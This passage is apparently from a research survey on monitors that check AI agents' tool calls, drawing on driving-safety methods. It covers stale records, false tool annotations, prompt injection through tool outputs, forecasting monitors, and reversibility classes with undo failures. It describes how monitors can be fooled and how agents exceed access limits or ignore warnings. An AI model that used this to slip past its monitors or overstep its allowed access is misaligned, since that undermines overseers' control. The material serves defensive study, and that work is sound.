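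The proofs behind simplex, shields and RSS assume correct inputs and a world that stays within set bounds. A monitor for tool calls makes similar assumptions when it checks a refund against an order record or relies on a tool to do only what its description states.

### How much margin sensor error adds

Kobayashi and colleagues make the pool controller safe again by considering every temperature the water might have. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 degrees, a reading of 29 means the water is between 26 and 32 degrees. Heating it by 4 to 8 degrees is safe in every case. With a possible error of *e* degrees, the range of safe adjustments is 10 − 2*e* degrees wide, so if the error can exceed 5 degrees, no adjustment is certain to be safe. The designer then needs a better sensor or a weaker safety condition.

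Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues applied the same idea to driving in *PURSS* (2020), short for Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety. The car's perception software reports a set *S* of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The car may take only the actions that RSS permits in all of them:

Safe(*S*) = {*a* : *a* is in Safe(*s*) for every *s* in *S*}

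For example, the software might be 95% confident that a pedestrian is between 29 and 31 metres away. The car's action must be safe at every distance in that range. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that the confidence level is then a lower limit on the probability that the action is safe.

In another PURSS example, the software estimates the front car's speed at 30 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the resulting RSS safe distance if the rear car also travels at 30 metres per second and its other values match those in the earlier RSS example. The last row assumes that the errors are normally distributed even at the extremes.

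| Confidence | Lowest speed the front car may have | Safe distance | Added margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed known exactly | 30 m/s | 102.8 m | – |
| 68% | 29 m/s | 106.4 m | 3.7 m |
| 95% | 28 m/s | 110.0 m | 7.3 m |
| 99.9999999% | about 24 m/s | about 123 m | about 20 m |

At 95% confidence, the front car would be slower than the assumed minimum in about one case in forty, which is far too often for collision avoidance. Czarnecki's slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, which predate the PURSS paper, give an example in which a car has to detect whether anything blocks its lane, and locate the object to within 5 centimetres, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹. An error probability of 10⁻⁴ is enough for telling a moving vehicle from a stationary obstacle. When the software can't classify an object with the required confidence, the car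 takes the more cautious action.

Czarnecki concluded that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, likewise say that safety targets for critical manoeuvres are considerably higher than the measured reliability of perception. PURSS also depends on software that estimates its own errors correctly. Hoss and colleagues describe a detector that reports 80% to 90% confidence in cases where a pedestrian is present only 70% of the time. Such a detector would produce sets that are too small.

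Koopman and colleagues argued against feeding probability distributions into the RSS formula because this could give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also thought that treating a case as the worst when it is only probably the worst hides the problem. One of them, Weast, later co-authored PURSS. They were right about what PURSS gives up, but their own method of dividing driving conditions into regions also leaves some probability that the car picks the wrong region.

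Other researchers correct for perception errors elsewhere in the system. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart et al., 2022) limits the probability that the true envelope is larger than the one the car applies. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) keeps a controller that is safe under perfect perception and looks for ways to correct the perception software's output. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a verifiable safety layer, because uncertainty estimates can flag a doubtful output but can't give a deterministic guarantee.

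### What a tool-call monitor has instead of sensors

The monitor of the shop's agent has no camera or radar. It may learn about the world from four sources, depending on its design.

| Source | What the monitor learns | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs | The state of orders, stock and payments | The record is out of date or incomplete, or contains a stranger's text |
| Tool descriptions | What a call will do | The tool's developer made a mistake, forgot an update or lied |
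| Logs | What the agent has already done | A call took another route, or a tool misreported its result |
| The agent's own account | Why it wants to make the call, and what the customer agreed to | The agent misunderstood, or somebody misled it |

Logs are usually the most reliable of these because the application writes them, but they record only what the tools reported. If the payment service takes too long to answer, the log may show a refund as failed when the money has gone out. The agent may then try again, and a daily cap that adds up only successful refunds won't count the first payment.

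A correct rule can fail in the same way when a stock record is stale. Suppose an item must be in stock before the agent may send a prewritten email promising a replacement. At 10:00 the agent looks up a lamp and finds one left. Another customer buys it at 10:02. When the agent asks to send the email at 10:05, the monitor finds a count of 1 in the session's history and approves the call, so the shop promises a lamp it doesn't have.

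A car's distance reading also goes out of date, but physics limits the error, so a safety margin can cover it. A single order can reduce the shop's stock from 50 lamps to none, so a similar margin on the stock count would have to cover all 50.

As an example of a false description, suppose the shop connects a delivery company's tool for looking up the status of a return. The company marks the tool as read-only, and the shop's rule lets the agent call read-only tools without approval. But the tool also closes the return and triggers a refund. The monitor applies the rule correctly and approves a refund that nobody has checked. The company may not have lied, since it could have added the refund in an update and forgotten to change the description.

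### Careless drivers and hostile authors

The RSS safe distance protects the rear car if the car in front brakes no harder than an assumed limit, whether the driver ahead brakes by mistake or on purpose. The limit is plausible because tyres and brakes restrict how hard any driver can brake, including a malicious one.

Text has no comparable limit. A sentence in a customer's complaint can request anything from an apology to a refund of every order, and its author can choose the wording most likely to mislead the model that reads it. A monitor's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker. If a monitor misses 1% of hostile texts chosen at random, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, whereas ordinary sensor noise doesn't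 adapt to a car's weaknesses.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that learned perception is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A stale stock count, on the other hand, is an ordinary error that involves no attacker.

Developers can also limit what a tool returns. If the stock tool can return only a whole number, a hostile supplier can still report a false count but can't include an instruction to the agent. The monitor then doesn't receive any information that a number can't express, such as a note that the last lamp has a cracked base.

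### Hiding untrusted text from the monitor

Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier so that hostile text in them can't sway it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is similarly "architecturally blind" to outside content. The monitor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls. The history includes each tool's name and arguments and a brief summary or status of the result.

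AgentVisor makes three checks in order:

1. Does the tool suit the assistant's role under the developer's instructions?
2. Does the call serve the user's request or a legitimate step towards it?
3. Do the arguments match the people and things that the user named or the history established?

If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call. The revised call runs without another check.

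Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor on 4,900 cases in which the user was the attacker and 629 in which the attack was in outside data. They report that 0.65% of attacks succeeded and that the agents' usefulness fell by 1.45% on average. All the attacks used hand-written text, so the result may not apply to attacks that a program has optimised. Six of the seven types of attack in outside data were also weak, succeeding in fewer than 4% of cases even without a defence, but the seventh succeeded in 45%.

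Hiding the text protects the monitor from instructions, but not from false facts. If an outdated record lists one lamp in stock, a summary of it will too. If a language model writes the summary, hostile text may also influence what it says. AgentVisor's threat model assumes that attackers can't alter the tools, so it doesn't cover a tool that does more than its description states.

The monitor also loses information it may need to recognise a legitimate call. When a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, only the email shows which tasks the user meant. A monitor that can't read the email has to rely on a summary, ask the user or risk blocking the task.

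### Reading the true state independently

A monitor can also look up the facts itself, as Agent-C does. Just before the shop's email goes out, the monitor could query the stock database through its own connection and find that no lamps are left. If it finds one left, someone could still buy that lamp before the email goes out, so the shop would have to reserve it first.

A second reading helps most when its errors have different causes from the first one's. If two independent sources are each wrong once in 1,000 cases, both will be wrong together only once in a million. But if a lamp broke in the warehouse and nobody recorded it, the agent and the monitor will read the same false count from the database. Koopman and colleagues mention a similar problem with sensors, whose failures may be correlated.

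Some facts have no second source. The shop's records don't show whether the lamp arrived broken, so the monitor has only the customer's word and perhaps a photograph. It can verify the order, the price and any earlier refunds, which limits how much a false complaint can cost. If the shop refuses every refund that depends on an unverified claim, it will also refuse honest customers. To check records independently, the monitor also needs its own access to customer and payment data, which gives the shop another system to protect.

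### Accepting tool annotations only from trusted sources

An independent query of the stock database wouldn't reveal the delivery tool's hidden refund. The shop could follow the Model Context Protocol project's suggestion and automatically approve a tool labeled read-only only if it trusts the server that provides the tool. The monitor would then ignore even accurate labels from unknown servers, so staff would have to confirm many harmless calls. Since people approve most such prompts, the extra confirmations might add little safety.

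A trusted source can also be wrong. The delivery company might already be on the shop's trusted list when it adds the refund to its tool, so the shop would have to review each tool again after an update. But a tool that runs on the company's own server could change without the shop noticing.

*Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* describes a car that uses untrusted information more selectively. External hazard warnings, which may be unreliable, can make the car slow down gently, but every other safety-critical action requires confirmation from its own sensors. The paper argues that this car is as safe as one without the warnings.

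The shop could treat annotations from unknown servers in the same way. A "destructive" label would make the monitor ask for confirmation, while a "read-only" label would not remove any check. False labels could then cause unnecessary confirmations but could not get a dangerous call approved. The shop would still lose the time that accurate read-only labels could have saved.

### Measuring errors against the verified state

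A monitor's overall error rate doesn't show whether it misjudged the calls or judged them correctly from false data. Driving researchers have proposed a way to separate these causes. In the tests that Hoss and colleagues review, a reference system records the same scene as the car's own sensors, and the testers compare the two. They can apply the RSS rules to both versions:

- In a safety-critical miss, the situation is dangerous according to the reference data, but not according to the car's perception.
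- In a safety-critical ghost, it is dangerous only according to the car's perception. For example, the car might brake sharply for a pedestrian who isn't there.

In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no practical demonstration of this comparison on real driving data. The shop could try it on a random sample of calls. Staff would use a warehouse count, the payment provider's records and a check of what the tool changed to establish the true state at the time of each call. They would then run the monitor on the original observations and again on the verified state. If it approved a harmful call on the original observations but vetoed it on the verified state, false data caused the miss. If it approved the call both times, the shop would need a better rule or judge.

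The sample would have to be large. If staff found no misses caused by false data in 1,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A random sample would also mainly measure ordinary errors. To learn how the monitor handles hostile text, the shop would need testers who try to mislead it, and a more skilled attacker might still succeed even if the testers failed.

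## Can the consequences of a tool call be predicted before it runs?

Even a monitor with perfectly accurate records has to predict what a tool call will do. Prediction is manageable for the car approaching a wall because the physics is known, the prediction has to cover only the 3.3 seconds the car needs to stop, and a stopped car can stay where it is.

No equation describes how a customer will react to an email promising a replacement lamp. The customer may reply within a minute or quote the promise in a complaint a year later, and no later action by the agent is certain to resolve the matter. The effects of a database migration are partly predictable because the database applies the script by fixed rules, but those rules don't cover what happens to another program that reads a column the migration deletes.

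### Simulating a power grid one step ahead

Power grids are a favourable case because engineers already have simulators for them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, describe a monitor for a language-model agent that has to relieve overloaded power lines, which usually takes several tool calls. For each proposed call, SiLR works as follows:

1. It copies the simulator and applies the call to the copy.
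2. A solver calculates the steady state that the grid would settle into.
3. SiLR compares the overloaded lines before and after the call.
4. If the call passes the comparison, it runs. Otherwise the agent proposes another, with up to three proposals per step.

Let *S*(*s*) be the set of overloaded lines in state *s*, and σᵢ(*s*) the severity of the overload on line *i*. A call that leads from *s* to *s′* passes if

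*S*(*s′*) ⊆ *S*(*s*), and σᵢ(*s′*) ≤ max(1.05·σᵢ(*s*), σᵢ(*s*) + 0.001) for every *i* in *S*(*s*)

The call must not overload a new line or make an overloaded one noticeably worse. A simpler gate could check only that the sum of the overloads doesn't rise, but it could allow a dangerous change. If a call changes the severities of two overloaded lines from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one overload nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can avoid this kind of error.

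They compared several gates on simulated grids, with Qwen3-14B as the agent. The table shows how many runs ended with no overloaded line.

| Gate | Three scenarios, 21 runs | All 24 scenarios, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | – |
| Allow only calls that end every overload | 0 | 0 |
| Let the total rise by at most 5% | 9 | 96 |
| Allow no new overloaded line | 20 | 113 |
| SiLR | 21 | 120 |

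No single call could end every overload, so the strictest gate rejected every first step and never succeeded. The gate based on the total often accepted a call that looked like progress, and then the agent got stuck.

SiLR has no backup controller. When it rejects a call, the grid's lines stay overloaded, so the design assumes that the grid can wait for a better proposal. A check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds. In 60 runs with hostile text in the agent's prompt or observations, no attack succeeded, because SiLR checks the simulated grid and does not use the agent's text.

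The guarantee requires the real grid to end up in exactly the same state as the copy. This was true in the tests because the "real" grid was also a simulator. The 5% allowance can also compound, so an overload could grow by about 48% over eight steps without failing a check.

The same method works for any tool that a monitor can run exactly on a copy. Caper did this for shell commands, and the shop could try its migration on a copy of the database. That would show what the script does to the data, but the shop would also have to copy and run the nightly program to find out that it will fail.

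### Asking a language model to imitate the tool

Most tools have no such simulator, so researchers have used language models to imitate the tools. ToolEmu, the 2024 test cited earlier, did this so that developers could test an agent without building each tool. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 31.2% for this approach. A false alarm during testing wastes a developer's time, but one in a live monitor would block a legitimate action, such as a customer's refund.

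*Gecko* (2026) gives the agent simulated tools at runtime. The agent tries a plan on them, revises it if it fails, and then uses the plan that worked to guide its real tool calls. This helps only if the simulated tools behave like the real ones.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can predict the effect of one tool call. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the state. On the 400 original test cases, they predicted the new state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. With reasoning turned on, accuracy on calls that changed something was 19% to 25%.

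A larger set, with 100 cases for each number of changes, shows how quickly accuracy falls.

| Changes caused by the call | States predicted correctly, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |

Some wrong predictions contradicted information in the prompt. In one case, the call marked a task as completed. The state listed the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message saying it was already completed. In another case, the call added three wildlife observations, and three models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75.

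The models often predicted the tool's response correctly but got the state wrong. For four of them, this happened in 50% to 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. A monitor that judged a forecast by whether the predicted response looked plausible would therefore miss many errors.

The scoring is stricter than a safety monitor needs. A prediction counts as wrong if any field differs, even a timestamp that nobody could know in advance. A refund monitor needs the amount and the recipient, not the exact time of the payment. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore a poor estimate of how often a forecast would lead to a wrong veto. They do show that a model given a tool's code can't reliably work out what the code does, so a shop that has the code would do better to run it on a copy.

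### How errors grow over several steps

Predicting harm that develops slowly requires longer forecasts, and each step adds a chance of error. If a forecaster has a 0.95 probability of being right about each step and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right about all *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ.

| Steps | Probability that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
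| 20 | 0.36 |

Forecast errors are rarely independent. If a forecaster wrongly predicts that a payment will fail, it will probably also be wrong about everything that depends on the payment. But some errors don't affect later steps, and a monitor can correct its forecast whenever an actual result arrives.

*From Word to World* (2025) found that language models' simulations stayed consistent over many steps in well-structured environments but drifted in open-ended ones. With one agent, starting a simulation from real search results raised its consistency from 56% to nearly 100%. For the shop, a forecast should be more reliable if it starts from the actual order record than if the model also has to predict the record.

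### SafePred's forecasts in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor to protect agents that operate a computer through its screen. The monitor avoids simulating a long chain of steps. In the paper's motivating example, an agent upgrades the computer's own version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but system services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

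Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the safety policies and up to seven recent steps. The model describes in words what will change immediately and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It also lists any policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and its plan.

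Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. WASP tests web agents against prompt injection, and the OS-Harm tasks Chen and colleagues used cover both prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. HarmonyGuard, which also ran on Qwen3-Max, judges actions without forecasting their consequences.

| Monitor | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
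|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved safety and task completion, though a language model judged compliance. Average token use rose from about 133,000 to 248,000. The average delay roughly tripled, as it did with HarmonyGuard.

The results are weak evidence that SafePred can predict delayed harm like the Python upgrade. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk and 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent complied in all but three of those 44 tasks without any monitor, so there was little left to prevent. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms. When they had the monitors label individual actions in recorded WASP runs, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Much of SafePred's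 advantage may therefore come from the advice it gives the agent.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large forecaster with a small network that takes an average of 25 milliseconds per call. Like ReGuard and ProbGuard, it learns from runs of agents. It keeps a numerical summary of the session, predicts how the proposed call would change that summary, and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up so far. Risk can build up through steps that look routine individually. For example, an agent might expose an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared workspace and later creating a public link.

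In tests on recorded runs with slowly developing harm, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs. With live agents, its safety rate was 72.92%, which leaves more than a quarter of cases unsafe, and it preserved 90.38% of the agents' usefulness. Lin and colleagues report that this was the best trade-off between safety and usefulness among the monitors they tested.

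### What happens when agents must obey the forecasts

A monitor can forecast correctly and still fail to make the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested forecasting and its effect on decisions separately. They compared agents under three conditions:

- With no prediction, the agent acts without an outside forecast.
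- With optional prediction, the agent can consult a forecaster and is free to ignore it.
- With binding prediction, the forecaster checks each eligible action, and the monitor blocks those it rates as too risky. It also checks every revised action.

They used four models as agents, and each model also made its own forecasts. One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office tasks with limits on which tools and data the agent may use. The table shows the HarnessAudit scores for safety and task completion, both out of 100.

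| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

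Binding predictions made all four agents safer on these tasks. Task completion did not fall for Gemini and fell only a little for Qwen, but it fell by 4.66 points for GPT-5.6-Terra and 8.43 for GLM. The average number of tokens per task rose by a factor of 6.31, from about 135,000 to 850,000. Qwen's safety also improved by 2.7 and 3.7 points when two other models served as its forecaster.

Results on the household tasks, from the IS-Bench benchmark, give less support to forecasting. Binding predictions raised Gemini's share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20.38% to 32.98%. The share fell slightly for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra, and from 28.29% to 21.15% for GLM. Token use rose by a factor of 3.15.

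Optional forecasts helped little in either environment. Agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. After consulting it on digital tasks, they usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that many agents are reluctant to use a forecasting tool, and that larger or more capable models are more so. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to file a compliance report, and the benchmark then recorded an access violation.

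### Missed risks and corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models could predict, on recorded runs, whether the proposed action or a particular later one would violate a safety rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and up to three on household tasks. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the proposed action, although their overall accuracy changed little. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that never warns is right 95% of the time.

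The decline varied by model, and Qwen-AgentWorld detected risks fairly steadily at every distance. The test was also harder than a monitor's usual job, because the models had to predict the agent's later actions as well as their effects. A monitor can check each later call as it comes, so it needs the long forecast mainly when an early call removes the safe options, as opening the valve at 94 litres did in the water tank.

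In another test on the digital tasks, Zhao and colleagues altered the binding forecasts and, separately, replaced them with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table shows safety and completion scores for three agents.

| Information used by the monitor | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
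| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result from a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecasts produced the highest safety scores because the agents accomplished very little. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

In another variant, the monitor gave Qwen an irrelevant explanation. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.56, while its completion score fell to 71.92. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions. But in this variant and three similar ones, the monitor still used the original risk judgement to decide what to block. The results therefore show that blocking can improve safety even when the agent gets a useless explanation, but not that the forecast was unnecessary.

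Using results from a copy instead of normal forecasts raised Gemini's safety score by about 10 points, which suggests that poor forecasts had made it less safe. Qwen and GLM became no safer, so better forecasts of single actions would probably not have helped them much.

One household case shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though the strip was still live. The monitor allowed the action, and the task failed its safety check.

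### Comparing forecasts with real effects

Researchers would have to compare forecasts with what real tools do to find out whether the forecasts are good enough for tool calls. *MCP-Persona* (2026) shows one way to start. It tested simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 recorded interactions with the real ones, half of them failures. It reconstructed the state before each call so that the simulated tool started from the same point as the real one.

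A test for monitors would add calls that cause harm, including some that do so only several steps later. The forecaster would predict each call's effects before the testers ran it on a faithful copy of the environment, and the testers would score the predictions only on facts that matter to the safety rules. They would report missed harms and false alarms separately for each type of tool and each number of steps ahead.

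They would also run the same agent with three monitors: one without forecasts, one with forecasts and one given the true effects from the copy. If the monitor given the true effects prevented much more harm than the one with forecasts, better prediction would be worth pursuing. If it prevented no more, the weakness would lie in how the monitor judges the effects or how the agent responds to a veto.

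This design would work for migrations if the copy included the programs that depend on the database. Testers can't copy an email's recipient, so they would have to send real emails and see what people did. They could check forecasts only for the emails the monitor allowed.

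## Can irreversible tool calls be recognised and undone?

A monitor may be able to tell whether a tool call can be undone even when it can't foresee everything the call will do. If the shop has a complete copy of its database, staff can restore the data after a bad migration, even if nobody predicted what the script would delete. The monitor could then let the agent make reversible calls freely and use forecasts and human approval only for the rest. The artificial pancreas could not use this approach because it could not remove insulin once given.

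Some prediction is still necessary, because restoring the database doesn't reverse what the nightly program did while a column was missing. Somebody has to know beforehand that the program depends on the column.

Reversible calls can also do harm. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for an afternoon and then restores it, the shop has still lost that afternoon's sales. Most irreversible calls, such as sending a customer a correct email that can't be recalled, are harmless. A monitor that vetoed every irreversible call would therefore stop much of the agent's ordinary work.

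### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes for tool calls, for use alongside limits on severity and authority.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
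| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the complete previous state.
- Whoever has to undo the call can already write that state back without another person's help.
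- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes may meet the first condition but fail the other two. Disclosure can't meet the third, because no backup can make a reader forget a message. A tool call meant to send content to outsiders is therefore R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

Each tool has a record that gives its class, with separate rules for particular arguments. For instance, a file-editing tool can drop to R0 when the call asks only for a preview. Such a rule has to recognise a specific safe form. Checking that a database command begins with SELECT is not enough, because the command normally only reads data but may call a function that changes something. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unrecognised call is R4.

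The shop could lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first. If the copy failed, the edit would keep its original class. The classifier only checks for confirmation that the copy exists. It doesn't make the copy, restore it or look for effects elsewhere.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4, the highest class. These are draft judgements about tools and don't measure how often agents cause irreversible effects.

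Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. For most of the tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches, so the review isn't an independent check. Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change something without asking. Of the 31 tools the registry puts there, only one kept its rating, while fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would have to reverse it.

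The protocol's own annotations offer another way to classify tools. Besides the read-only and destructive labels, they include a hint for whether a tool deals with an open world of outside parties. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints as follows:

- A read-only tool is R0.
- Any other open-world tool is R4.
- A closed-world tool is R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't.

Classes derived from the hints differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that the registry rates irreversible had read-only hints. Under the hints, an agent could use 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, but would need approval for 41 tools that the registry lets it use without asking. The registry's labels are themselves doubtful, so the comparison can't establish which side is right in each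 case. But the hints can't express compensation, so they can never put a tool in R2.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools. A monitor that follows the protocol must assume that a tool without hints is destructive and open-world, which is safe but leads to many unnecessary prompts. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server as a second check.

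MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal for a hint that marks a tool's effects as reversible. The hint would distinguish a tool that moves files to a recycle bin from one that erases them, but like the read-only label, it could be false. The Model Context Protocol project argues that if an annotation's usefulness depends on it being true, software should enforce it as a contract. For the recycle bin, that could mean checking that a test file can be restored before relying on the hint.

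### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and a later version of τ-bench to see when such a monitor would have requested approval. Attackers had reached their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

The session guard adds a rule to the five classes. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. It would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simple rule that requires approval only for writes would have required it for 18, and a rule that requires approval only for high-severity calls would have required it for nine.

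All 11 additional cases depend on how the guard treats requests for web pages. Such a request looks like a read, but its address can carry private data to the site's owner. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reads, the guard also caught only 18 cases. The gain therefore comes from recognising that web requests can leak data, which a read/write rule could also do. It doesn't show that the distinctions between R1, R2 and R3 help.

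The guard also did not reduce the number of prompts. Across 1,209 runs without attacks, it would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Since people approve most prompts, even dangerous ones, so many prompts could undo much of the benefit. Saving copies of private files beforehand would have removed only one of the 1,904 prompts, because few calls qualified.

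### When undoing one change erases another

Suppose the shop's monitor saves a copy of the returns policy at 9:00, just before the agent rewrites the paragraph on broken goods. At 9:30 a colleague adds a paragraph on holiday returns. At 10:00 somebody notices that the agent's paragraph is wrong and restores the copy, which removes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an edit on four small text files. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's change. Each result in the table was the same for all four files.

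| Later change by a colleague | Restore whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

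The same problem appeared in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work. The documented way to undo a commit, or saved set of changes, is to move back one commit. If a colleague has made another commit since, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The undo also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, because it restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge.

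In the database program SQLite, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo procedure then deleted the table. This returned the database to exactly its original state but lost the new row. An undo test therefore has to check that later work survives as well as that the mistake is gone.

A safer undo restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. When someone had changed the same row since the agent's update, this procedure left the newer value alone. SQLite's ROLLBACK command could not undo the agent's update because it had already been committed before the tool returned.

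The class can also depend on where a tool runs. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text field, while Safari did not. None of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor. The researchers chose all these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show ways an undo can fail, but not how often it does.

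### When compensation goes wrong

Many effects cannot be undone exactly, but a later action can compensate for them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight ways an agent's external effects can end up inconsistent with its task. Three are failures of compensation.

When a payment service doesn't answer, the agent can't tell whether a charge went through, so it may issue a refund to be safe. If there was no charge, the agent has given money away. A refund tool can prevent this by checking for the original charge before it pays.

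In the second case, compensation is incomplete. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable.

The third concerns other people's reactions. A supplier may act on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier has done. In the shop, a customer promised a replacement lamp might throw the broken one away, and a correction email wouldn't undo that.

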